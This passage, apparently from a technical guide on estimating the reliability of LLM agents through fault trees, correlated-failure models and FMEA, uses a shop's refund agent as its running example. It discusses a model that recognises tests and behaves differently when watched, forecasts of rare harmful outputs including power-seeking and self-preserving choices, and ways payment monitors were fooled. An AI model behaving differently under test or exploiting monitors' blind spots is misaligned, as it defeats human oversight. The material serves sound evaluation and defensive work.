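The evaluation used four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two programming benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. Its most useful result is that the mix of tasks can affect one model's overall success rate much more than another's. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but only 55% of those in RACE-H, a set of school exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H. If the share of RACE-H tasks in a mix of the two rises from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's overall success rate falls from 87% to 59%,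 while Sonnet's falls only from 89% to 85%. Simple weighted averages are enough to show this, however.

Simulated data with a known success rate of 58.6% gave a stricter test. With 1,900 simulated results and the correct weights, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, while a plain Beta model without prior knowledge gave 57.8%. With 19,000 results, all the methods came within about one percentage point of the true rate. Some of the published figures for this larger sample must be wrong, because in two cases HIP-LLM's central estimates lie outside its own 90% interval. The evaluation therefore gives no good reason to think HIP-LLM is more accurate than simpler methods. HIP-LLM's advantage is that readers can see how the prior influences the estimates.

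The interval covers only sampling error and disagreement about priors. It takes the weights as given. In the experiments, these came from benchmark sizes, which gave programming 15% of all use. The interval also assumes the scoring is correct and each task starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools. The method could still apply to the refund agent if it keeps no notes between customers and the analyst counts each complete request as one task.

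They examined the effect of memory by asking 300 BoolQ questions in a single session. To represent the resulting dependence, they raised the assumed success rate from 91.5% to as much as 94.5% and found that the final curves moved smoothly. But raising the success rate doesn't represent dependence between tasks, which can make failures cluster without changing the average success rate.

### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

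Some failures are so serious that the shop would want to know about them even if they never occurred in testing. A count of passes and failures discards information about them. If the agent correctly refuses one request on 99 runs out of 100 and another on every run, a single run of each will probably both pass.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that lost information. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model gives a particular bad output, which they call the elicitation probability. If the output is a fixed piece of text, they can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise they estimate it by sampling many answers to the query and counting the bad ones.

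Much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, so the forecast concentrates on those. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Under fairly general conditions, −log Q(n) should shrink by a constant factor every time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

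Suppose the one-in-100 query in the shop's tests produces a forbidden refund with probability 10⁻⁸, and the one-in-1,000 query with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the forecast continues as follows:

| Number of requests | Forecast for the worst request |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻², or 1 run in 100 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹, or 1 run in 10 |

A single run of each of the 1,000 test requests would almost certainly have shown no failures at all.

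The main experiment used queries that asked for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but larger errors in the rest raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the sampled queries, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also gave forecasts that were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

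Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average when estimating the chance that at least one of many queries produces the target output. In a smaller trial closer to the shop's situation, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of calculating token probabilities. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

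They also tested ordinary use, where no one is trying to misuse the model. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions that each included a power-seeking or self-preserving option. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent would do with real tools.

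Errors of this size rule out precise budgeting, but the shop can still use the forecast to see whether a test with no failures included requests that are close to failing, and which ones. The ten requests with the highest elicitation probabilities are good candidates for a new rule in the rule check, even if the shop never uses the extrapolation.

The extrapolation is accurate only if the trend continues. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude, and they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. They did not study changes in the kind of query. If fraudsters invent a new trick next month, its chance of success can't be estimated from the ten worst requests in this month's test.

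### Failure rates per hour of work

An agent that works on one task for hours seems more like a continuously running pump, so a failure rate per hour may seem suitable. Much of the available data comes from the research organisation METR, which compares agents' success with the time people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts.

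Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

This is the pump formula again, with a failure rate of 0.693 per hour. The reasoning is that a longer task has more steps, any of which can ruin it. Under this formula, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success.

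The formula also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. For an 80% success rate, tasks must be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For 99%, they must be about 1/70 as long, and for 99.9%, about 1/700. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so Ord's formula puts its 80% horizon at 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

Later evidence fitted a constant failure rate less well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported 80% horizons that were a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate predicts about a third. By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had abandoned the constant rate. The Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve, has an extra parameter k that equals 1 if the rate is constant and is smaller if the rate falls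 during the task. The best fit had k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6.

The choice of curve greatly affects estimates at high reliability. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a constant rate gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 3 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon 20 times higher. Ord concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain", and METR's researchers say that they can't measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

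It is also doubtful that the rate really falls as an agent works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and in each hour of work an agent fails on 10% of the remaining easy tasks and 90% of the remaining hard ones. It then succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second and 11% in the third, although it is constant for each kind of task, because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

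Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish between the two explanations, because the difficulty is the same in every run. Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyse METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any of the main analyses. For several leading models, the results suggested a rising rate. But this conclusion holds only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and METR's data isn't enough to determine whether it is.

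Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times each in a 24-step version and in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b.

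Arithmetic chains are very different from office work, but the result is a reason not to measure a failure rate on short tasks and multiply it by the length of a long one. If an agent's real tasks take four hours, the analyst should test it on four-hour tasks and enter the share that fail in the fault tree as a probability per demand. The refund agent's requests are short, so the shop can leave time out of its estimate.

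### When the tests do not resemble use

All these estimates assume that the test demands are like the real ones. More tests reduce sampling error but don't correct a mismatch between the two. Suppose the agent passes 30,000 tests, none of which contains a forwarded email, while 0.5% of real requests do. The tests support a bound of 0.01% only for requests without a forwarded email. The agent could fail on all the others, so the shop can only claim that the overall failure probability is below about 0.51%. Running 300,000 tests of the same kind would lower this figure to 0.501%.

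Repeated runs can make a test look larger than it is. If the shop runs 100 messages ten times each without a failure, the 3/n formula applied to all 1,000 results gives a bound of 0.3%. But if each message always comes out the same way, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3%. Zhao reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. In the voting study by Tunctürk and colleagues, the best model's 70 runs without a failure covered only seven substances.

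Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each of m messages gets r runs, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same message, the test is worth about

m × r / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

independent demands. With a ρ of 0.5, the shop's 1,000 runs are worth about 180, and the bound is about 1.6%. To estimate an overall failure rate, the shop should therefore spend its budget on new messages. Repeats are worth paying for when it wants to know how close a particular request is to failing, as in the forecasts of rare outputs.

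A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It could recognise a test from invented customer names, tidy order numbers or a payment tool that never pays. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and follows the policy perfectly in those, but behaves as usual in the rest. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean tests show how it behaves in real use, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, the results give no bound. The analyst usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises, so there is no simple correction.

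The shop can make tests harder to recognise by using logged requests with their original photos and order records. A better check is to audit a random sample of live requests after the agent has handled them. If 300 audited requests contain no forbidden refund proposals, the 1% bound applies to real use, whether or not the model can recognise tests. A clearly higher failure rate in the audit than in the tests could mean that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or that the test requests were unrepresentative. The auditors need to look at what the model proposed as well as what the shop paid, because the barriers may have blocked some forbidden proposals.

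Test cases may not resemble real requests. Live data avoid this problem but accumulate slowly, and the count restarts whenever the configuration changes. At 1,000 requests a month, the shop would need 30 months without a failure to support a bound of 0.01%. If the provider replaces the model every six months, the shop collects at most 6,000 live requests on one version. Even if it audits all of them and finds no failure, the lowest bound it can support is 0.05%.

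An agent that rewrites its own instructions or stores lessons from past work shortens this period further. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each such change the system keeps as a new version that needs new tests. The shop could instead use results from the old version as a prior for the new one, for example counting 3,000 old tests as 300. That would lower the bound sooner, but the discount of nine tenths would be a guess about how much the two versions have in common.

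## Combining probabilities when failures are not independent

The refund tree multiplies a tested value for M by the chance that the barriers let the refund through. This is correct only if the failures are independent. If something makes them tend to occur together, multiplying at an AND gate gives a probability that is too low and makes a backup look more reliable than it is.

The bad batch of bearings missing from the pump tree is a shared cause. An analyst who knows about a shared cause can add it to the tree as a separate event, like the pumps' power supply. For shared causes nobody has identified, engineers use a correction factor.

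### The beta factor

In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables all the parts at once. The other failures are independent. If each of two parts fails with probability p, then

- c = β × p is the probability of the shared cause,
- i = (p − c) / (1 − c) is the probability that a part fails by itself when the shared cause is absent, and
- P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × i².

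With β = 0 the result is p², the usual product. With β = 1 it is p, so the second part adds nothing.

Each pump fails with probability 0.01. If a tenth of these failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the probability that both pumps fail is 0.00108, almost eleven times the 0.0001 calculated by assuming independence. Adding a third pump from the same batch would lower it only to about 0.001, because the bad bearings would stop that pump too. Buying the second pump from another manufacturer could help more, by lowering β.

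The value of β has to come from records of parts that failed together. For language models, researchers have begun to collect such data.

### Two agents that run the same model

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents fail on the same task. They preregistered the hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis for their main experiment before collecting the data. The experiment consisted of 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The tasks came from retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored the results.

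The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller Mistral model in another 6,000, and a Google model in the rest.

| Model of the second agent | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Second agent's failure rate when the first failed | Second agent's failure rate when the first succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.4% |
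| Ministral 8B (same company) | 73.6% | 97.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different company) | 79.4% | 87.3% | 6.0% |

When both agents used the same model, one failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

Using a different model weakened the link between the agents' failures. Ministral is a weaker model that often failed alone, which lowers its share in the first column for a reason unrelated to shared mistakes and makes it seem better than Gemma. The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 784 for the same model, 131 for Ministral and 107 for Gemma. The gap between 131 and 107 is within sampling error, so changing the company as well as the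 model had no measurable further effect. In two smaller experiments with other arrangements of agents, a different model again weakened the link, but the effect of a different company was inconsistent.

A handoff can produce joint failures even if two models have nothing in common, because the second agent receives the first one's mistakes. The smaller experiments help rule out handoffs as the whole explanation. In one, agents answered without seeing each other's work, and two agents with the same model still had an overlap of 83% to 85%.

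The experiment compared only one alternative model from each company, and both alternatives differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as in origin, so it can't show that the choice of company never matters.

Suppose the shop has two agents that each fail on 5% of requests, and a forbidden refund goes through only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both agents fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of requests. If instead both agents fail on 90% of the requests where at least one fails, they fail together on about 4.7% of all requests. The second agent then catches only about one in twenty of the first agent's failures. In the beta-factor model, β is about 0.95.

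The 90% overlap comes from agents that failed on more than a third of their missions, and it may be lower for better agents. When Bhardwaj and colleagues put Grok 4.5 in first place, it failed on 1.7% of missions, the second agent failed on 5.9%, and the overlap was 29%. With a 29% overlap, the shop's two agents would have a joint failure rate of 2.2%, which is less than half of 4.7% but still nine times the rate for independent failures.

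Dependence has the opposite effect when every part has to succeed. In missions where both agents used the same model, both succeeded 59.7% of the time, while multiplying their success rates gives 38.1%. When failures are positively dependent, a fault tree that assumes independence therefore overestimates the failure probability of a chain of steps (an OR gate) and underestimates that of a part with a backup (an AND gate).

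### Other evidence that models share mistakes

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a vote on their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that their separately written programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence predicts. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. Later work found that such systems could still be more reliable than a single program, though by less than if their failures were independent.

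Companies train language models on overlapping text, so their models are likely to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

The loss from correlation can be expressed as a number of votes. If N voters are equally accurate and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that they are worth about

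N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent voters. This is the same correction as for repeated runs of one test message. However many voters join, the result never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.4, a thousand models are worth fewer than two and a half.

Two measurements are close to or below that level. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge language questions, and found that the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek predicted the movements of financial assets. Three independent voters with the same accuracy would have produced a correct majority 64.9% of the time, but the models' majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. The correlation between the models was 0.96, so the three were worth 1.03 votes.

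The benefit of using a model from a different developer is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, while Bhardwaj and colleagues found no consistent effect. The 2025 study counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues' handoff experiment counted any two failures on the same mission. A team that wants a second opinion loses little by choosing a model from another developer, but it shouldn't treat the two models as independent in a fault tree.

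The 2025 study also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. If that pattern continues, better models will fail less often, but a second model will catch a smaller share of the remaining failures.

### What a vote is worth

Tunctürk and colleagues included a beta factor when they did the calculation for three models that vote on chemical hazard statements. They excluded three of their 270 calls because those calls had failed for technical reasons. They used HIP-LLM to estimate a range for each model's failure probability, assuming that 80% of real requests concern substances with several hazard statements.

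| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

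The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models. It was much better than the two weaker models, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. When the two weaker models make the same mistake, they outvote the best one.

The calculated range assumes that the voting step itself fails on 0.1% of requests. If it failed on 5%, the range would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which is about the same as Gemini's rate without voting.

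Changing the beta factor from 0 to 1 raised the top of the calculated range only from 6.2% to 7.2%, partly because the shared cause can't be more frequent than the failures of the strongest model, which hardly ever failed. The formula therefore leaves out causes that affect only Gemini and Qwen, although the vote goes wrong mainly when those two fail together. On substances with several statements, Gemini failed on about 10% of runs and Qwen on about 43%. Both would fail on about 4% of runs if their failures were independent, but on about 10% if every Gemini failure coincided with a Qwen failure.

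In the experiment, Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although independence predicts about three such runs. This is only weak evidence that their errors are less correlated than in the other studies, because all seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance and Qwen's came from three others. With seven substances, there was a four in seven chance of no overlap even if the substances each model failed on were unrelated to the other's.

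Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small. The 267 usable calls cover only nine substances, so they are equivalent to between nine and 267 independent requests. The ranges in the table reflect different prior assumptions but not sampling error. When the researchers counted each substance once, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4%–33.5%, and the calculated range for the vote widened to 4.8%–40.7%. These ranges overlap too much to show whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is more reliable.

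### Limits that need no assumption about dependence

An analyst who doesn't know the dependence can calculate the best and worst cases instead. If two agents each fail on 5% of requests, both fail on at most 5%, when their failures always coincide, and possibly on none, when they never do. For m parts with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the general limits are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest of the p's.

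These limits, named after Fréchet and Hoeffding, hold for any pattern of dependence, but they are often too wide to be useful. For example, four agents that each succeed on 75% of requests may all succeed together on as many as 75% of requests or on none. The second case occurs if each agent fails on a different quarter of the requests. For m agents, the lower limit is zero whenever their average success rate is at most 1 − 1/m.

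Data on how often pairs of agents succeed together narrows the possible range for the chance that all of them succeed. Suppose each of three agents succeeds on 60% of requests, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. Without the pair data, the chance that all three succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. With it, the chance must be between 33% and 46.5%. The upper limit is 46.5% because all three can't succeed together more often than any pair does. The lower limit comes from the 60% of requests on which the first agent succeeds. The second agent also succeeds on 46.5 of those 60 percentage points, and so does the third, so their successes must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all requests.

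Bhardwaj and colleagues automate this reasoning with a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a quantity under a set of constraints. Three agents can succeed or fail in eight combinations, and the probability of each combination is an unknown. These probabilities can't be negative, must add up to 1, and must match the measured rates for single agents and pairs. The program finds the lowest probability that all the agents succeed under these constraints. To allow for sampling error, the analyst can replace each measured rate with a confidence interval.

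The researchers tried this on four agents in 717 missions. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them.

| Data used | Limits from the measured rates | Lower limit after allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.6% |
| Single agents, pairs and groups of three | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.2% |

The figures an analyst could defend are in the right-hand column, and they are far below the observed 53.3%. If a team can run the whole system, counting how often everything succeeds is simpler, and the researchers recommend it. The linear program is for teams that have tested some parts of a system together but never all of them. The number of unknowns doubles with each additional part, so the method is practical for four agents but not for fifty.

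A common alternative is to fit a standard formula for dependence to the data on pairs, but this can mislead. In the example with three agents, one such formula gives a 39.2% chance that all three succeed, although the same pair data are also compatible with 33.0%. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a system whose true value was 33.0% and used the formula to calculate a 95% lower limit. The limit was correct in only 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% with 2,000 missions, because the additional data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

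### Errors along a task

Dependence also matters within a single agent's work. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it completes 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%.

If step failures are not independent, an agent that averages 99% accuracy per step over 50 steps could complete anywhere from 50% to 99% of runs without an error. The rate is 50% if no run contains more than one error, because the errors are then spread across as many runs as possible. It is 99% if the agent gets every step wrong in 1% of runs and no steps wrong in the rest.

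The analyst can avoid this uncertainty by measuring the error rate only on steps where every earlier step was correct. Multiplying the corresponding success rates gives the exact chance of a flawless run, whatever happens after the first error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses this approach for models that track a changing state. Their error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one.

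Agents that work with real tools show a much larger difference. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs, most of which have every step labeled as correct or incorrect.

| Kind of work | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
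| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

With the software figures, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run, and the average task took 28 steps. Multiplying the chance of success at each step gives a 25% chance of a flawless run if the overall 4.8% error rate is used, and 43% if the 3.0% error rate for steps that follow a correct step is used.

These figures don't prove that one error causes the next, because some tasks are harder than others and errors will cluster in the hard ones even if no error affects later steps. A mistake may also leave the agent with a broken file or a wrong belief, and later steps that build on it count as wrong too. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) controls for task difficulty by comparing repeated runs of one model on one task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports the effect: after a tool call outside the usual set for that task, the next call was 22.7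 percentage points more likely to be unusual as well. Something else about those runs could still explain both unusual calls.

Inserting errors on purpose can test whether earlier errors make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100, even though every history was the same length. Larger models were no less susceptible.

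Earlier errors can cause later ones, but not in every model or harness. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In models that don't reason first, removing old answers from the history reduced it. The task tested was far simpler than an agent's work, where a mistake can change files or bookings as well as the text of the conversation.

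Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested a remedy on one small model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. The model numbered a series of records, and the researcher once added 10 to the number in its history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. For the refund agent, the harness could begin each step with the total already refunded on the order, taken from the payment records rather than the conversation.

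Avoiding every error matters less if the agent can correct its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates this with a simple model in which an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible at each later step. If the agent never recovers from errors, it has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, that figure rises to about 60%.

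Recovery often depends on feedback from outside the model. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents overlooked most of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of those tasks. An overall recovery rate would therefore poorly predict how often the refund agent recovers, since it gets no error message when it pays a false claim.

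### When the model and its barriers fail together

To multiply correctly in the refund tree, the shop needs to measure V, the rule check's miss rate, on the forbidden refunds this model actually proposes. It needs to measure H, the approver's miss rate, on the ones the rule check missed. The approver's miss rate on a general set of test cases may be very different.

For example, the 5% for H could come from a test in which 5% of the false claims had convincing fake photos, and the approver accepted 62% of those and 2% of the rest. Suppose that 5% of the model's forbidden proposals also have convincing fake photos. The rule check only looks for a photo, so it passes all of these and about one in nineteen of the others. In a million requests, the refunds then break down as follows:

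| Forbidden refunds | With a fake photo | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model proposes | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| The rule check passes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| The amount is too small for approval | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| The approver accepts | 248 | 8 | 256 |
| The shop pays | 848 | 608 | 1,456 |

M and V are 0.02 and 0.1, as in the original tree. But half of the refunds that pass the rule check involve fake photos, so the approver accepts 256 of the 800 refunds they review, or 32% instead of 5%. The total rises from 1,240 to 1,456.

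The increase is modest only because most refunds never reach the approver. It would matter more if the shop lowered the approval limit so that only 20% of forbidden refunds skipped approval. This change cut the total by 61% in the original tree, but with the fake photos it would reduce the total by only 37%, from 1,456 to 912. The shop might then prefer to spend the money on checking photos.

The table is a small Bayesian network. The event "fake photo" has arrows to the model, the rule check and the approver, and each has one failure probability when the photo is fake and another when it is real. Such a network can represent a known shared cause directly, where an ordinary AND gate would need a separate branch for it. Researchers have also applied Bayesian networks to whole workflows. Tunctürk and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Custers and Aslansefat, whose method monitors uncertainty while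 a multi-agent system runs by passing calibrated confidence values from one stage to the next. Tunctürk and colleagues object that this method assumes the rule for combining the agents' answers never fails, and that it uses a benchmark in place of an operational profile.

A barrier helps most when it uses evidence the model didn't have. A second language model that looks at the same photo may accept the same fake, but a person who opens the returned parcel will not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling them exploited a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best equally safe rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

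Only 800 forbidden refunds reach the approver per million requests, so measuring its true miss rate directly on 300 of them would take about 375,000 requests. Two alternatives need less testing. The shop can ignore the approver and use the number of forbidden refunds that pass the rule check, 2,000 per million requests, as an upper limit that holds however the approver performs. Or it can test the approver separately on claims with and without fake photos, and weight the two results by each kind's share of the forbidden refunds that pass the rule check. Estimating those shares takes far fewer requests, because the shop can save every forbidden refund the model proposes in testing and run it through the rule check.

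## Scores and probabilities based on expert judgement

The shop can count how often its agent proposes a forbidden refund, but it can't learn from testing how many fraudsters will target it next year. It would also struggle to measure a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies, such as telling a customer that a cracked kettle is safe. Analysts fill these gaps with judgement, giving scores from 1 to 10 in an FMEA and estimating probabilities in fault trees and larger risk models.

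### The fault in the risk priority number

Multiplying the three scores into a risk priority number can put failures in the wrong order. Suppose an analyst scores two failures as follows, where a high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, but rare and easy to detect | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
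| Moderate in every respect | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

A team that works down the list will fix the moderate failure first, although the other one could kill somebody.

The scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplying the scores assumes that it is twice as bad, which nobody has established. The product also gives all three scores equal weight. AIAG and VDA (2019), the American and German car industry associations that publish FMEA manuals, point out that a product of 80 can come from very different failures. Twenty-one combinations of scores give 80, including (10, 2, 4), which could be a rare but fatal failure, and (1, 8, 10), a frequent one with hardly any effect.

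The occurrence score also distorts the risk priority number. In older manuals, each score stood for a range of probabilities, and a failure that was at least 50% likely scored 10, according to Quality Digest (2020). If each point below 10 meant a tenfold drop in frequency, lowering the score from 4 to 2 would make the failure a hundred times rarer but only halve the risk priority number. Scores on such a scale are logarithmic, so adding them would make more sense than multiplying them.

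In June 2019 the two associations merged their manuals into a single handbook, which AIAG (2019) presented as the first international guide to FMEA. The handbook replaced the risk priority number with a table that gives each combination of scores an action priority of high, medium or low. Severity has the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection, according to the software company PTC. The priority indicates how urgently the team should act and does not measure risk. A catastrophic failure can still get a low priority if the team judges it rare and easy to detect, so the priority is only as reliable as those judgements.

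### Scoring a language model's failures

The broad "wrong text" row is hard to score. Suppose the shop reads 10,000 replies and finds 200 with wrong text.

| Wrong text | Replies | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt names and similar slips | 190 | 2 |
| Promises the shop does not intend to keep | 9 | 5 |
| Advice that a cracked kettle is safe | 1 | 10 |

Grading a single row by its worst case would combine the severity of the one dangerous reply with the frequency of all 200. With scores of 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 8 for detection, the product is 480. If the analyst instead uses the severity of a typical slip, which is 2, the product is 96. A separate row for dangerous advice, with an occurrence score of 2, gives 160. Of the three figures, only 160 describes a failure that exists. The shop could write that row because it had already seen the dangerous reply, but for harms it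 hasn't seen, it would have to guess the frequency too.

Analysts can base the occurrence score on test results, but overall accuracy can be badly misleading when the important cases are rare. Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, a trade article, advises companies to treat an accuracy of 94% as a failure rate of about 6%. If 6% of scans show a tumour, however, a program that never reports one is 94% accurate and misses every tumour. The failure rate may also change after the analyst records it. Ranjith describes a model whose accuracy falls from 94% to 87% over six months without an alert, so its failure rate more than doubles.

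For detection, Ranjith recommends scores of 6 to 10, because AI failures are often silent. This applies to language models, since a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one. But if every failure scores in that range, the scores do little to distinguish one from another. Scoring each failure by what the barriers can detect is more useful. The rule check will detect a refund above the order's price, so that failure might score 2. If nobody reads the agent's replies before they go out, a false promise might score 10.

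### How far raters agree

Scores based on judgement are of little use if two competent people give very different ones. Medicine can provide evidence on this, because hospitals already use FMEA in radiotherapy. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) proposed using the same procedure for clinical work that involves machine learning. The hospital maps the whole process, does an FMEA, draws fault trees and then directs its quality checks at the largest risks. The quality of the result depends heavily on the experience of the people doing the analysis, as Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) note about radiotherapy in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*.

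The closest measurements for language models come from studies in which raters judged the clinical risk of chatbots' answers, a task that resembles filling in the severity column of an FMEA. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two evaluators put 119 of 120 answers about wisdom-tooth complications in the same risk class. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.979.

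In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters gave identical risk scores to 108 of 110 answers to surgical patients' questions (98.2%). Yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.491, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 1. Almost all the answers had the same score, so the raters would have agreed on most of them by chance, and the two disagreements lowered kappa sharply. The raters saw too few dangerous answers to establish whether they would agree on them.

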